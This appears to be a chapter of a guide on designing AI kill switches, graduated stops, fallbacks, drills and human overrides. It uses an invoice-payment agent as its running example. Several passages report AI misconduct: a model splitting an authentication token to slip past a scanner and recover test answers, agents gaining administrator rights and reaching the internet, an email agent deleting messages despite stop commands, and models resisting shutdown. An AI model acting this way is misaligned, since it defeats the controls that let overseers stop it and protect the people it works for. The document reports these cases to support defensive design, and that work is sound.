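The strength of an intervention is a separate choice from its level, since the company could slow down the whole agent or completely shut off one of its tools. The AI Kill Switch Act would make regulators consider graduated measures for the largest developers, but these measures are also useful in ordinary products. If staff can only shut everything down, they may wait until they are certain something is wrong, and by then the agent may have paid many more invoices.

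The mildest action is to slow the system down. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, an industrial robot normally goes into a safe state when a worker enters its enclosure, but a worker programming it may need it to move. The robot then travels at no more than 250 millimetres a second, slow enough for a person to avoid being hit, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. The invoice agent could similarly be limited to ten payments an hour, and make them only while a clerk is at the screen confirming them. The clerk's presence matters as much as the limit, because a slower agent still makes the same mistakes if nobody is watching.

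Restricting a capability is better when staff know which part is at fault. Fraudsters often write to companies posing as a supplier with a new bank account, so the agent's ability to change bank details is a good one to restrict separately. Without it, the agent can still pay established suppliers at their existing accounts.

A suspended agent keeps its working state, meaning its queue of tasks and its record of what it was doing, and can resume from there. This suits a fault that staff expect to fix within hours. Shutdown ends the agent's processes and withdraws its credentials, so staff have to start it afresh without that state. Shutdown is the better choice if someone may have tampered with the agent, for instance by hiding in an invoice an instruction to pay a different account, because a suspended agent might follow that instruction when it resumed. Staff should save a copy of the state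 for investigators before they shut the agent down.

After any of the stronger actions, the fallback has to keep essential work going, and *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for the disruption. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of actions that "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system, and that it depends on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond.

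For invoices, the fallback could be a clerk, the older software that the agent replaced, or a second AI supplier. A clerk can use judgement but is slower. If the agent handles 400 invoices a day and a clerk handles 50, one clerk can cover an eighth of the work, so the plan should list which bills come first, such as those from suppliers who would otherwise cut off electricity or deliveries. The older software may keep up with the volume but will leave unusual invoices for later. A second AI supplier could do most of the work if it does not depend on whatever has failed. During the June suspension, a company could have switched from Fable 5 to another Anthropic model, but in an outage of all Anthropic's services it would have needed a different provider. Changing models would not have helped if the duplicates came from an error in the company's own supplier database.

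The designer also has to decide what triggers each action. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends defining measurable levels of AI capability, such as the ability to replicate without human help, that each trigger a specific response. The same method works for more ordinary faults. One duplicate payment might trigger the hourly limit, and a second on the same day might suspend the agent. Staff should still be able to shut the agent down immediately, since trying the milder steps first would waste time in an emergency.

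### Three ways to stop a machine

Once people have decided to stop a system, they also need to know how it will come to rest. Machinery engineers have long had to answer this question, and an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** cut the power to the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) at once.
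- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

The manufacturer chooses among the stop categories through a risk assessment, as Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains. Category 0 requires the least from the control system, but cutting the power does not always stop the machine at once. A separate Schneider Electric manual warns people to stay out of the machine's zone while it coasts to a halt. Category 2 lets work resume immediately, but wenglor's *Stop Category* says it may not be used to shut down a machine when there is danger. Rainbow Robotics' robots monitor their position during a category 2 stop and cut the power if they move.

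The same distinction is useful for software. Suppose the invoice agent is sending a batch of 40 payments and records them in the accounts software only at the end. An administrator kills the program after the 23rd payment, which is the equivalent of a category 0 stop. The bank has received 23 instructions, but the accounts still show 40 unpaid invoices. If a clerk takes over and pays all 40, the stop will have caused 23 duplicate payments.

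In the equivalent of a category 1 stop, the agent would start no new payments, the accounts software would record what the bank had already received, and the agent would then lose its credentials. The software should make this record without relying on the agent, because the agent may be malfunctioning. If someone has taken control of the agent, it is better to cut off its bank access at once and sort out the records afterwards. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its credentials intact, which is reasonable during routine maintenance but risky after an unexplained payment.

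The EU's Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, has further rules that a software designer could borrow. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit someone to restart it. Clearing an alarm on the invoice agent should likewise not release the payments waiting in its queue. When machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The invoice agent might have a separate program that sends its payment file to the bank every night, and a stop that didn't also halt this program would let the file go out. The regulation also requires that losing power or a network connection create no hazard, and that the machine not drop whatever it is holding. Similarly, the agent must not lose a half-finished batch.

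### Why "off" can be dangerous

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually be made safe by cutting its power. A walking humanoid robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting power immediately (a category 0 stop) can make it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. It might be better for the robot to lower itself to the ground before the power goes off, though this takes time and needs working motors.

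Safety standards for self-balancing robots are still incomplete. ISO, the international standards body, lists its requirements for industrial models as a committee draft. In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, complained that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button".

A driverless car can also do harm by standing still. In December 2025 a power cut darkened roughly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many also sent requests for the company's staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The Next Web (2026) reported that the surge of requests overwhelmed the system and that dozens of cars stopped and blocked streets. The cars also got in the way of emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department,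 said responders had to move cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Fortune (2026).

On March 31, 2026, a system failure stopped more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis on roads in Wuhan, China, according to OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides, The Republic reported. Police received no reports of injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

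"Minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue driving. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the San Francisco jams show why the term needs a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. Without one, a company might count a halt in a busy lane as a safe outcome. The Machinery Regulation already goes further for autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse vehicles. A remote supervisor may stop or start such a machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movement and surroundings, directly or through a camera.

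American regulators now pay attention to where robotaxis stop. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers. California will penalise companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Thirty minutes is a long delay for an ambulance, so designers should treat the limit as a minimum standard and aim to clear the way sooner.

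San Francisco also shows how a human fallback can fail. A support team large enough to help a few cars was too small when a single event left many needing help at once. The invoice company will have the same problem if it has only enough clerks to handle a few difficult invoices a day, because after a shutdown they will have to handle every invoice.

When someone switches off a clinical tool, the danger may be that nobody else notices. Suppose a hospital uses software to warn nurses when a patient shows signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If an administrator switches it off mid-shift, a nurse may take the lack of warnings to mean that every patient is well. In a safer design, the screen would show that monitoring is off, nurses would receive a list of patients the tool had already flagged, and staff would return to checking vital signs by hand on a fixed schedule. If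 the tool was giving wrong advice, the hospital should also remove that advice from patients' records or mark it as unreliable.

### The invoice agent, action by action

For the invoice agent, the safe state is a pause in new payments, with a reliable list of what the bank has received and a person ready to pay the urgent bills. The details differ from one action to the next:

| What the agent does | Override | Safe state | Fallback | Can the company undo the act? |
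|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the amount on an invoice | Rejection: a clerk corrects the figure | The invoice waits for a check | A clerk types in the figures | Yes, until a payment relies on it |
| Matches an invoice to a purchase order | Rejection: a clerk removes the match | The invoice shows as unmatched | The older matching software, or a clerk | Yes, until a payment relies on it |
| Emails a supplier | Stop: an administrator withdraws permission to send | Messages stay as drafts | A clerk sends the urgent ones | No, it can only send a correction |
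| Changes a supplier's bank details | Rejection, or a stop that withdraws permission to edit | The old details stay in force and payments to that supplier wait | A clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | The record, yes; money already sent, perhaps not |
| Schedules a payment for a later date | Rejection: a clerk cancels it | The invoice stays unpaid, with its due date visible | A clerk reschedules it | Yes, until the bank carries it out |
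| Works through a batch of payments | Takeover: a clerk finishes the batch | The batch pauses between two payments, with a list of what the bank has received | The clerk continues from the list | Unsent payments, yes; sent ones, often not |
| Sends a payment to the bank | Stop: an administrator blocks the agent's bank credential | No new instructions leave, and staff compare the accounts with the bank's records | A clerk pays urgent bills after checking for duplicates | Often only if the recipient returns the money |

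The last column should guide where the company puts its effort. A clerk can easily correct a misread amount hours later, but overriding a payment after the money has left may achieve nothing. The company can move some actions into the safer group by adding a delay. If the accounts software holds every payment for four hours before passing it to the bank, a clerk who spots a duplicate within that time can cancel it. Few suppliers would notice the delay, and the company could still let a person release an urgent payment immediately.

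## Building a stop that arrives in time, is obeyed and has been tested

A four-hour hold gives a clerk time to cancel a bad payment, but many agents take actions that nobody can delay, such as trading shares or deleting files. An override can then only limit the damage, and its effect depends largely on how quickly it works.

### Where the time goes

Five delays separate the start of a fault from the last harmful action:

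- **Detection:** a monitor or a person notices the fault.
- **Alert:** the news reaches somebody who can act on it.
- **Decision:** that person decides whether to stop the system.
- **Command:** they find the right control and use it.
- **Effect:** the system halts, after finishing or dropping whatever was under way.

The number of actions a system can take in that time is the number of agents multiplied by the delay, divided by the time each action takes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes, and fifty such agents take 9,000.

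A fault that sent the invoice agent round in a loop might make it send a payment every ten seconds. With some illustrative times, the company could compare a stop that waits for an administrator with one that software triggers:

| Delay | What happens | An administrator decides | Software pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The accounts software finds two payments for one invoice | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
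| Alert | A message reaches the administrator on duty | 3 minutes | None |
| Decision | The administrator checks whether the alert is real | 30 minutes | None |
| Command | Someone or something pauses payments | 1 minute | Under a second |
| Effect | Payments already on their way go through | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | | 37 minutes, or 222 payments | About 3 minutes, or 18 payments |

A faster button would barely reduce the administrator's total time, because deciding takes most of it. The company could also leave the decision with the administrator and slow the agent down. If the accounts software forwards no more than ten payments in any 60 minutes, the agent can send at most ten during those 37 minutes.

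Detection is hard to quantify because each step of a harmful sequence may look innocent. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that tried to recover the answers to a test from the system that scored it. A scanner blocked the first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole string never reached the scanner. OpenAI responded with monitoring that follows an entire session and can pause it if the model seems to be working around a restriction. The invoice company could likewise watch for a new supplier, a change of bank details and a large payment within the same hour, each of which is ordinary by itself.

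### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Early detection did not help OpenAI in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

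They had another chance in early July, when Artifactory, a service that stores software packages for OpenAI's systems, went down after sustained activity by the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that staff opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the service and closed the hole through which agents had gained administrator rights. The repair blocked only that route and left the agents running, and less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet again.

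OpenAI has since set time limits for its staff. Its monitoring software examines the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting a concern. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

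If staff used both periods in full, the agents could keep acting for an hour after detection. At one action every ten seconds, one agent would take 360 actions and fifty would take 18,000. The rule is therefore much too slow for a fast attack, though it would have been quick enough for the events of June and July, which took place over weeks.

The new rule's main strength is that it requires a pause when responders are in doubt. The June alert was genuine, so responders following the rule could not have dismissed it as false. If the alert counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test, however harmless the message board seemed.

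Doubt about an alert should usually lead to a pause. Let p be the chance that the alert is genuine, H the harm a pause would prevent if the alert is genuine, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H). If a needless pause costs the invoice company €500 and half an hour of a real fault costs €20,000, the company should pause whenever p is above about 2.4%. The threshold is higher when stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a driverless car in a busy lane.

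The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI is working towards graduated responses, with the end goal that severe problems trigger a shutdown without a human decision. OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt tests across the company by workload, type of agent or type of task. This would shorten the command step because responders would not have to find each agent.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence that it would catch a different-looking attack as early.

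### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its order-routing software for about 45 minutes. No AI was involved, but the US securities regulator's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), are unusually detailed about how that time was spent. According to the findings, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

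A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, the setting that now switched on the new code instead switched on an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The routine had once counted the shares it traded to detect when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the routine, so the server kept sending orders.

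Knight had a warning before it made any of these trades. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old routine. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the warning went unused.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, raised no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, which staff had to memorize.

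Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its engineers looked for the fault while the software kept trading, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated the old routine there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the engineers had disconnected it first, they could have searched for the cause without losing $10 million a minute.

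The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate its positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one. The SEC announced in a 2013 press release that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, far less than it had lost because nothing blocked the orders.

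### The OpenClaw case and a stop path outside the model

A stop command can also arrive promptly and have no effect. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting them anyway. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed the processes there and lost hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete, despite repeated commands to stop.

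According to Yue, the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this "context window" has to hold the emails as well as the conversation. When it fills up, the agent condenses the older material, a step known as compaction, and details can be lost. Because Yue had given her instruction only in the chat, it was almost certain to disappear eventually, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* explains. Compaction would not have removed a permission. If Yue had been able to give the agent read-only access to her mailbox, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

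Compaction explains why the agent started, but not why it was so hard to stop. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases such as "stop" and "abort" that end a task if the user sends them as a complete message. By default, the software passes any other message to the model, which takes it into account at its next step. A message like "stop, those are my tax records" is therefore only more text for the model to interpret. In a test version numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "please stop", "stop openclaw" and phrases in other languages to the list, and made the software accept exclamation marks. Before that, a frightened user who typed one of these phrases had probably just sent the model another message.

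A longer list helps, but users in a panic will still use words that are not on it. A large button in the app that sends a fixed command would be safer. A more serious weakness is that OpenClaw's instructions tell users to ask the agent to end background processes. If the agent is malfunctioning, stopping those processes depends on the part that is faulty.

Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, recommends keeping stop controls outside the agent's reasoning. The invoice company could put its stop in the accounts software, since every payment must pass through it. Before forwarding a payment, the software would check a setting that staff can change but the agent cannot. If an administrator set it to "paused", the agent might keep producing payment instructions, but none would reach the bank. The stop would work the same way whether the model had misread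 an invoice, lost its instructions or tried to get around the rules. Emails to suppliers do not pass through the accounts software, so they would need their own check.

Users also need to know what a stop command stops. In OpenClaw, the chat command ends the current session, while a separate command on the host computer shuts down the program that connects the agent to its chat apps. Users often confuse the two, according to AllThings.How. It also helps if the software reports a failed stop, because a user who sees no message may assume the stop worked. Since mid-February, when a user resets a session, OpenClaw has first tried to abort the work in progress and has reported an error if the work does not end in time, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

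### When nobody answers

If an alert arrives at three in the morning while the administrator is asleep, the system's design determines whether the agent keeps running or pauses until someone responds. OpenAI is building a system that ends its tests automatically if the people it pages do not answer within a short time. The invoice company might give its administrator five minutes to acknowledge a serious alert before payments pause.

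This arrangement fails if the alert never goes out, for instance because the monitoring software has crashed. A keep-alive signal avoids this problem because the system halts when it stops receiving a regular message. Nitzberg's idea of sending every data-centre chip a message each minute works this way, as does the switch that a worker must hold while programming an industrial robot. An operator can stop the system by withholding the signal, and a cut cable or crashed monitoring software also stops it.

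The designer has to choose how many missed messages the system will tolerate. If the invoice company sends one message a minute and one in a thousand gets lost, an agent that halted at the first gap would stop needlessly about 1.4 times in a day of 1,440 messages. If it halted only after three missed messages in a row, and the losses were independent, a false stop would happen about once in 1,900 years. Real network faults tend to last several minutes, so false stops would be far more frequent than that, but still much rarer than if the agent halted at the first gap. Waiting for three missed messages also means the agent would keep running for two to three minutes after an operator withheld the signal, long enough for up to 18 actions at one every ten seconds.

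The source of the signal matters as much as its timing. A signal from the agent's own server will continue however badly the agent behaves, and one sent automatically by a separate computer shows only that the computer is switched on. The invoice company could instead have the accounts software send the signal only while its duplicate check is running and no serious alert is unanswered. The signal also needs protection, because an attacker who could forge or block it would control the agent's stop.

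A time limit is simpler still, since the system halts unless someone renews its permission to run. Long runs may be riskier. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board the longer they were allowed to work on a problem. Tasks that no model had ever solved had a similar effect. They made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that has failed to match an invoice after 20 minutes should therefore hand it to a clerk.

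### Who may stop the system alone

The people nearest to a fault often lack the authority to stop the system, or are unsure whether they have it. Nitzberg told Hall that people would have to decide when to stop a system, possibly before they had all the information. A useful policy therefore specifies a warning sign that staff can recognise and an action they may take without asking permission. The invoice company's policy might allow any clerk to pause all payments after seeing two payments of the same amount to the same supplier on one day.

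Restarting should be harder than stopping. A needless pause delays payments by a few hours, but a hasty restart can repeat the original fault, so the company could let one person stop the agent and require two to restart it. OpenAI plans to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve the return to normal.

The wider or more dangerous a stop is, the less authority one person should have to order it. A clerk can safely pause payments alone, but suspending every agent in the company might require a senior manager, who must have a deputy for nights and holidays. In a hospital, a nurse should be able to reject a single sepsis warning, but not switch off the warnings for a whole ward.

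The software has to match the policy on who can stop the agent. OpenClaw discards stop commands from people who are not on the owner's list of approved senders. This keeps strangers from interfering, but it may also block a colleague who sees the agent misbehave and types "stop". The invoice company should add everyone its policy allows to stop the agent to the list, and give most of them no other permissions.

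### The off-switch game

An external stop path is harder to rely on if the system works against it. A system that has a goal and can plan may do so even without fearing death, because it can work out that it will not reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would do better, by its own measure, to leave the switch alone.

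Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options for an action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human will value the action.

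Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first asks a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch working, because it learns from the human's choice whether the action is good.

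Human error reduces the benefit of asking. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so asking is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if e is below one third. At an error rate of 10%, asking is worth 6.8. If the human decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth 2, and a robot that cares only about the human's interests should ignore the switch.

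The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so asking is better only if the human's error rate, e, is below about 2%. If the robot is completely certain, any human error makes asking the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots appropriately uncertain about what people want. However, they do not think everyone should have access to every off switch. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

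A single error rate is a simplification. In the paper, people make more mistakes when little is at stake. This favours asking the human, since people catch the worst actions most reliably. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the specific formulas for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, which it calls typically unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever shape the beliefs and errors take.

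Other assumptions are harder to relax. The robot must be trying to benefit the human. A system trained to maximise a fixed score, and certain that the score is right, has no reason to treat a stop as information. The human must also understand the proposal. Even a careful clerk will approve a fraud if the request shows "pay €4,000 to Miller Ltd" but not that Miller's bank details changed yesterday. Finally, the robot must do exactly what it proposed, and waiting must not reduce the value of the outcome. If the delay from each request reduced that value by 1, asking would be better only while e was below a quarter.

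A designer can also give the robot more reason to ask by making the switch hard to bypass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for bypassing the human as a possible extension. If that penalty were 2, acting at once would be worth 2 rather than 4, and asking would be better for any error rate below one half. This is one more reason to put the stop outside the model, where interfering with it takes effort and may leave traces.

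The game shows that obedience can be rational for a machine, but not that current models are built to make it rational. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* found that some models interfered with being shut down even when told to allow it, though clearer instructions made this less common.

### Microsoft's draft rule on shutdown

Developers can also try to train models to obey. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing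 the task. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and was asking for comments, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

The rule about failing a task is probably the more useful of the two in daily work. An agent that accepts a shutdown command but will do anything to finish its task until the command arrives can cause a great deal of trouble in 30 minutes. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a problem, and their persistence led many of them to exceed the limits set for them.

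A code of conduct is a target that training can miss. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) allows for this by listing loss of control among the dangers it tracks, defined as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A company that buys a Microsoft model should welcome the rule but also build a stop that works if the model breaks it. An obedient model is still valuable because it can bring its work to an orderly halt, while an external stop may interrupt it between two steps.

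Buyers should also check what a promised "kill switch" is. In May 2024, news outlets reported that 16 AI companies had agreed to one at a summit in Seoul. Hemingway compared the headlines with the text of the agreement and found a voluntary commitment not to develop or deploy a model if the companies could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The agreement included no way to halt a system that was already running.

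### Drills

Only a test can show whether all the parts of a stop path work together. Yue had tested her agent for weeks on a small practice inbox, and it had behaved well. But that inbox never filled the context window, so the test never triggered the compaction that made the agent lose her instruction. A drill for the invoice agent should therefore use a full day's invoices, a long-running session and the agent's normal permissions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its customer products rather than its research set-up. A drill with one set-up may therefore reveal little about how an agent would behave with the other.

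The company can test the technical part and the human part separately. Every night, a program could start a copy of the agent, connect it to a dummy bank, trigger the stop and count the payments that still get through. A few times a year, someone should plant a harmless fault, such as a duplicate invoice from an invented supplier, without warning the staff, and see what they do. Some of these drills should fall at night or during a holiday. At least one should require staff to stop the agent from a phone, and one should take place while the usual administrator is unreachable.

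In each drill, the company should record all five delays separately. It should also measure the total time from the start of the fault to the agent's last action, because the agent can keep acting for minutes after someone presses the button. The slowest result deserves more attention than the average. If five drills take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 minutes, the average of 12 is not close to any of them, and the 40-minute drill shows how long a stop might take when things go wrong. Other useful figures are the number of actions the agent takes after the stop command, the number of false stops each month and the time until the fallback has taken over the urgent work.

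Staff should also check that nothing else is still running, because scheduled jobs, background processes and any helper agents the main agent started may all continue after a stop. An old credential should no longer open the bank connection. The accounts should match the bank's records, and the agent should stay off until someone restarts it.

Drills can themselves cause harm. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened the controls on that one system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders. The disaster of August 2012 followed ten months later. Every drill should therefore end with someone removing the test data and confirming that the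 real system is back to normal. When a drill goes wrong, the company should also look for the same weakness in its other systems.

A decaying stop path usually shows signs between drills. Staff may have stopped reading a certain kind of message, as they had at Knight, or may close alerts as harmless without recording why. The on-call number may belong to someone who has left, or a supplier may report a duplicate payment before the company's own monitor detects it. Software updates can also break a working stop. OpenAI plans to run regular automated checks that its controls still work, and to have its own AI agents try to get past them.

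### What 300 clean drills prove

A run of successful drills is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a stop fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A stop that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 drills in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 drills without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in those 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. With no failures, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives approximately the same limit as the full formula, but this shortcut is too rough for small numbers of drills. For ten clean drills, the full formula gives an upper limit of almost 26%.

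A nightly automated test would reach 300 runs in about ten months. Unannounced exercises with real staff, held every three months, would take 75 years to reach the same number, so the company will never have comparable evidence about the human part of its stop path. It has to rely more on making that part simple and on pausing by default when people do not respond.

The 1% figure also applies only to conditions like those of the drills. Three hundred tests on a quiet server do not show whether the stop works when the network is overloaded, the agent has started fifty helpers or the fault has also disabled the monitor. The company can vary the drills to cover more conditions, but each condition then gets fewer tests. If it divides 300 drills equally among six conditions and the stop never fails, it can conclude only that the failure rate in any one condition is below about 6%.

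## Whether people use an override well

An override that works in every drill can still do harm if people use it at the wrong time. An overseer may accept a wrong output or reverse a correct one, so a fair test of oversight has to count both mistakes.

### How an overseer can add errors

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 of the invoice agent's decisions to pay or hold an invoice, and 50 of those decisions are wrong. The clerk catches 60% of the errors, which removes 30 and leaves 20. But the clerk also wrongly reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors. The company ends up with 58 errors, eight more than if nobody had checked.

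The clerk helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If they catch 30 errors, they must wrongly reverse fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2%. More generally, let m be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly reverses. Oversight reduces the number of errors when cm > w(1 − m), or w < cm/(1 − m).

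The break-even rate falls as the agent improves. If an upgrade cuts the agent's errors from 50 to 10, a clerk who still catches 60% of them removes only six, so the break-even rate drops to 6 in 990 correct decisions, or about 0.6%. If the clerk still wrongly overrides 4% of correct decisions, about 44 errors remain, compared with 10 for the agent alone.

Errors also differ in cost. Paying a fraudulent invoice is usually worse than holding a genuine one for a day. If a missed error costs €50 and a wrong reversal costs €10, the original 50 errors cost €2,500 without the clerk. With the clerk, the 20 missed errors and 38 wrong reversals cost €1,380, so the review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. The break-even rate rises fivefold, to about 15.8%. After the upgrade, the same clerk would again do slightly more harm than good, because errors would cost about €600 with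 the clerk and €500 without, before counting wages.

Few companies know their overseers' catch rate, but any company can have a second person check a sample of reversals. When there are only two possible decisions, each right reversal removes an error and each wrong one adds one, so the clerk reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. In the original example, 30 of 68 (44%) were right. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the clerk reduces total harm as long as more than one reversal in six is right.

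### Wrong advice in medicine

The catch rate depends heavily on automation bias, which overseers should stay aware of under the AI Act. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where a professional follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from omission errors, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

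*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors in reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

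Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A clerk who caught errors at the rate of the most experienced radiologists would find about 23 of the invoice agent's 50 errors, but would add more errors than they fixed if they reversed more than 2.4% of its correct decisions. At the rate of the least experienced, the clerk would find about ten errors, and the limit would be 1%. These figures do not estimate performance in clinics, because the researchers deliberately built up the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong.

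Other medical studies have had similar results. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were without any help. A smaller randomised study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written cases with risk estimates from a language model. The more advanced trainees' odds of showing automation bias were about one eleventh of the others' (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

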